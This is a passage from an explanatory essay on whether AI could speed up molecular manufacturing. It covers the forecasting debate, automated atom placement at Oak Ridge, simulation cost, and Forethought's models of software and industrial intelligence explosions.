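Measured against the collaboration's plan, though, CBN has completed the first step on a different material and barely started the second. The plan called for many such tools to be running in parallel by 2023, and nobody has done that yet. A minimum of sixty years now looks too confident, but a few preprints from one company are too little evidence to set a new date.

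### A million superintelligences

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years, not how fast human research was moving. He put the chance that a self-copying, diamond-like factory is physically possible at about 80 per cent, or 95 per cent if it could use any material. His "wild guess" was a 50 per cent chance of seeing something of the kind, and a 5 per cent chance of seeing the diamond-like version.

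He argues that nobody knows how much insight, computing and experiment the technology requires, and that the amount could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Human effort so far has not been enough, but a million superintelligences could supply far more of all three, so he thinks they have a reasonable chance of supplying enough.

titotal gave the diamond-like factory at most a 10 per cent chance of being possible, but agreed that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria probably is. The two disagreed more about the laboratory. An AI that relies on human technicians has to work at their pace, according to titotal, and one that does without them needs an automated laboratory that people would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought that people could simply act as the AI's hands, and that with a whole country's help the laboratory might take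 a year or two.

He also pointed out that someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted aircraft without knowing how to build one. But birds had already shown that things heavier than air could fly. Living cells likewise show that molecular machines can copy themselves in water, but nothing in nature does this with dry, diamond-like parts.

Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that he now mostly speaks of "covalently bonded" bacteria, because he found that "diamondoid" made people focus on the lack of a known way to build diamond mechanically. Another commenter, Muireall, explained that giving up diamond means giving up stiff parts, and that without them some steps fail and the machine needs constant repair and recycling, much as a cell does.

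Dropping diamond from the prediction therefore makes it more likely to come true but less relevant to computronium, because an engineered microbe could be extremely dangerous without helping anyone build a dense computer.

### Thirty-seven molecules at Oak Ridge

Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, describe an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper. It works with an STM at 9.7 kelvin and repeats five steps:

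1. The microscope takes an image, and a vision program finds the molecules.
2. A second program assigns a molecule to each target position.
3. A third program chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip.
4. The tip drags one molecule towards its target.
5. The microscope takes another image, and the third program receives a score.

The score is 100 if the molecule arrives, and otherwise rises towards 10 as the molecule gets closer. The researchers first tried settings largely at random and trained the program on the results, then let it keep learning while it built. The program settled on low voltages and high currents.

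The largest structure was a lattice of 37 molecules, which makes electrons on the copper surface behave like those in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. It took about 900 operations over 25 hours, according to the laboratory's announcement, republished by AZoNano as *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). An operation lasted roughly a minute, but each molecule in the finished lattice took about 24 operations and 40 minutes in total.

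A person can place a simple molecule in a few minutes, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough in Nanotechnology Shatters Limits of Precision* (2025). That figure comes from a different laboratory, so the comparison with Oak Ridge is rough, but the work there seems to have saved mainly labour rather than time.

Someone occasionally had to repair the tip, according to the announcement, although its opening describes the system as running without a human operator. Narasimha and colleagues call the process semi-automated. Molecules sometimes began moving the wrong way, probably because the tip had changed shape. The team also had to retrain the program when they used a new tip.

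Researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, had already reported in 2014 that a computer arranged cobalt atoms into the institute's logo without human help. The Oak Ridge program can also learn better settings from its attempts. But both systems slide particles across flat metal, which is much easier than forming strong bonds in a chosen place. Nobody has reported combining this kind of control with CBN's replaceable tools, which might remove the need for a person to repair the tip.

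### Where the time goes

AI already speeds up the preparation of simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that carry out a complex simulation method from start to finish. AZoM's *ChemGraph Brings AI Agents to Automate Complex Chemistry Workflows* describes other agents that turn a plain-language question into a series of chemistry calculations. Such work often requires a specialist with a doctorate.

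High-quality calculations can still take days or weeks on a supercomputer, as titotal notes. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms in density functional theory, the method chemists use most for solids, and with the seventh power in the standard form of coupled cluster, a more accurate method. A computer a million times faster could therefore handle about 100 times as many atoms with density functional theory, but only about seven times as many with coupled cluster.

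Even small molecules can be difficult to model. IBM (2026) reports making a ring-shaped molecule of 13 carbon and two chlorine atoms by removing atoms one at a time from a larger molecule. Its electrons influence one another so strongly that the researchers used a quantum computer to help model them, though IBM sells quantum computers and so has an interest in making this claim. The bonds in diamond or silicon are usually much easier to calculate, but approximate methods are least dependable when a tool transfers an atom, which is also when the tool is most reactive.

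A machine-learning program trained on quantum calculations can estimate the forces among many thousands of atoms with less computation than the quantum calculations need, though it is less reliable for arrangements unlike its training examples. New mechanosynthesis reactions will probably differ from those examples, because so few such reactions exist. Rama Vasudevan, who leads the Oak Ridge work, says in an ORNL article that people "do really well in sparse-data regimes", while AI does better with large problems that have many variables.

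Making a material can take longer than designing it. Berkeley Lab's *New AI Modeling Approach Accelerates the Development of Advanced Materials* says that finding a recipe for a new solid can take weeks to years of trial and error. The laboratory's model predicts which compounds will form as powders react, so chemists should need fewer attempts. They still have to heat the powders, sometimes to 800°C, and wait for atoms to move through them.

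Automated laboratories already exist, which favours Kokotajlo's view. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) reports that Qumus, a robotic system at Princeton University, makes graphene and builds transistors from it without human intervention. It plans its experiments, analyses the results and revises the plan. In one test, it started with no experimental data and worked for more than four hours to isolate a single flake of the required size, according to Graphene-Info's *New embodied AI system realizes first AI-created graphene and graphene FET*. Qumus peels and stacks ready-made sheets, so a laboratory for mechanosynthesis would need quite different equipment.

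A faster AI cannot shorten a chemical reaction, but it can learn more from each one. If synthesising and testing a new tool molecule takes three weeks, a laboratory can complete only about 17 rounds a year, however quickly the AI thinks. With enough equipment, the laboratory could try a thousand molecules in each round, and an AI that chose them well might need far fewer rounds than people would.

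If the 60-year estimate were half thinking and half physical work, an AI that thought instantly would cut the total to 30 years. To finish in three years, it would also have to cut the time spent on physical work tenfold, through more laboratories, better-chosen experiments or both. That seems possible for a very capable AI with plenty of equipment. To finish in a week, it would have to cut that time about 1,500-fold.

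### Which comes first?

A strict version of the argument for computing matter is circular. If an AI needs nanocomputers to become intelligent enough to invent nanotechnology, neither the AI nor the nanotechnology can come first.

The circle breaks if either nanotechnology or superintelligence can begin without the other. People have already begun developing the nanotechnology with ordinary computers, and CBN's carbon transfers needed no superintelligence. Each step also only has to make the next one easier. For example, engineers laid out Intel's first microprocessor by hand in the early 1970s, and later engineers used computers to design chips too complicated to draw.

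AI can also start without nanotechnology. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and contains no diamond nanomachinery, so human-level intelligence doesn't require computronium. Whether ordinary chips can support an intelligence far beyond ours is less certain, but no known physical limit rules it out.

However, escaping the circle this way weakens the original argument. If an AI on ordinary chips can invent molecular manufacturing, then machine intelligence has already advanced a long way without any new kind of matter. Kurzweil's revised timetable weakens the argument for the same reason, because it puts human-level AI before mature nanotechnology.

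### Three explosions on ordinary hardware

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has studied how an intelligence explosion might proceed without molecular manufacturing. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the industry that produces chips. The software loop would probably come first, because a new program can be in use within hours, while a new factory takes years to build.

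| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Needs molecular manufacturing? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Experiments and training runs, from hours to months | No |
| Chip design | Making and testing each design, from months to years | No |
| Chip production | Building factories and power stations, usually years | No |
| The material itself | Inventing molecular manufacturing, time unknown | Yes |

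A software explosion depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with a number *r*, which says how many times software doubles in efficiency each time the total research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software that is twice as efficient lets them do twice as much research. Each doubling then takes

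2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.2, each takes about 11 per cent less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, each takes about 19 per cent more, and it slows down.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use 1.2 as their central value for *r*, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 per cent, and more than ten years at about 20 per cent. These are structured guesses, because the range for *r* includes both an intelligence explosion and progress that slows down.

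The calculation also assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed supply of chips, but AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used spending data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. Substitution was quite easy in one version of their model, but barely possible in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The data available in 2025 therefore did not settle the question.

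There is more evidence that AI can improve AI than that an intelligence explosion will follow. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had made an important part of the training software for its Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, so it contributed a little to two of the three loops. Even where AI makes coding much faster, research will speed up as much only if coding was the bottleneck.

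Computing could grow a great deal on ordinary hardware. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency, an average of 47 gigawatts. Solar panels covering an area about the size of India could supply roughly 2,500 times as much power. If conventional chips also became 8,000 times more efficient, which is close to the limit set by thermal noise, the world could do about 20 million times as much computing as it did in 2024. This would be an enormous industrial project, but it would not require building anything atom by atom.

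### Robot factories before nanotechnology

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider how fast such a project could go. They expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and run factories that build more robots and factories. They estimate that this system could double about once a year with existing physical technology. Nanotechnology comes last, with machines that might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

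The yearly doubling is the estimate that matters most here, and nobody has tested it. Doubling every year would require robots that can do nearly every job in mining, construction and manufacturing, along with enough land, ore and political permission. A shortage of one specialised machine could hold up everything else, as missing motors would hold up Phoenix's self-copying factory.

Their order of events seems more plausible than Yudkowsky's, because each stage uses equipment from the one before. Ben Snodin, who has studied the risks of advanced nanotechnology, reached a similar view in his reply to titotal. He expected molecular manufacturing to arrive relatively late if AI was speeding up all technology, though perhaps still soon in calendar time.

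Molecular manufacturing could matter a lot at that point. A 2,500-fold expansion takes about 11 doublings. Robot factories that doubled every year would need about 11 years, while machines that doubled every week would need less than three months if they had enough energy and raw materials.
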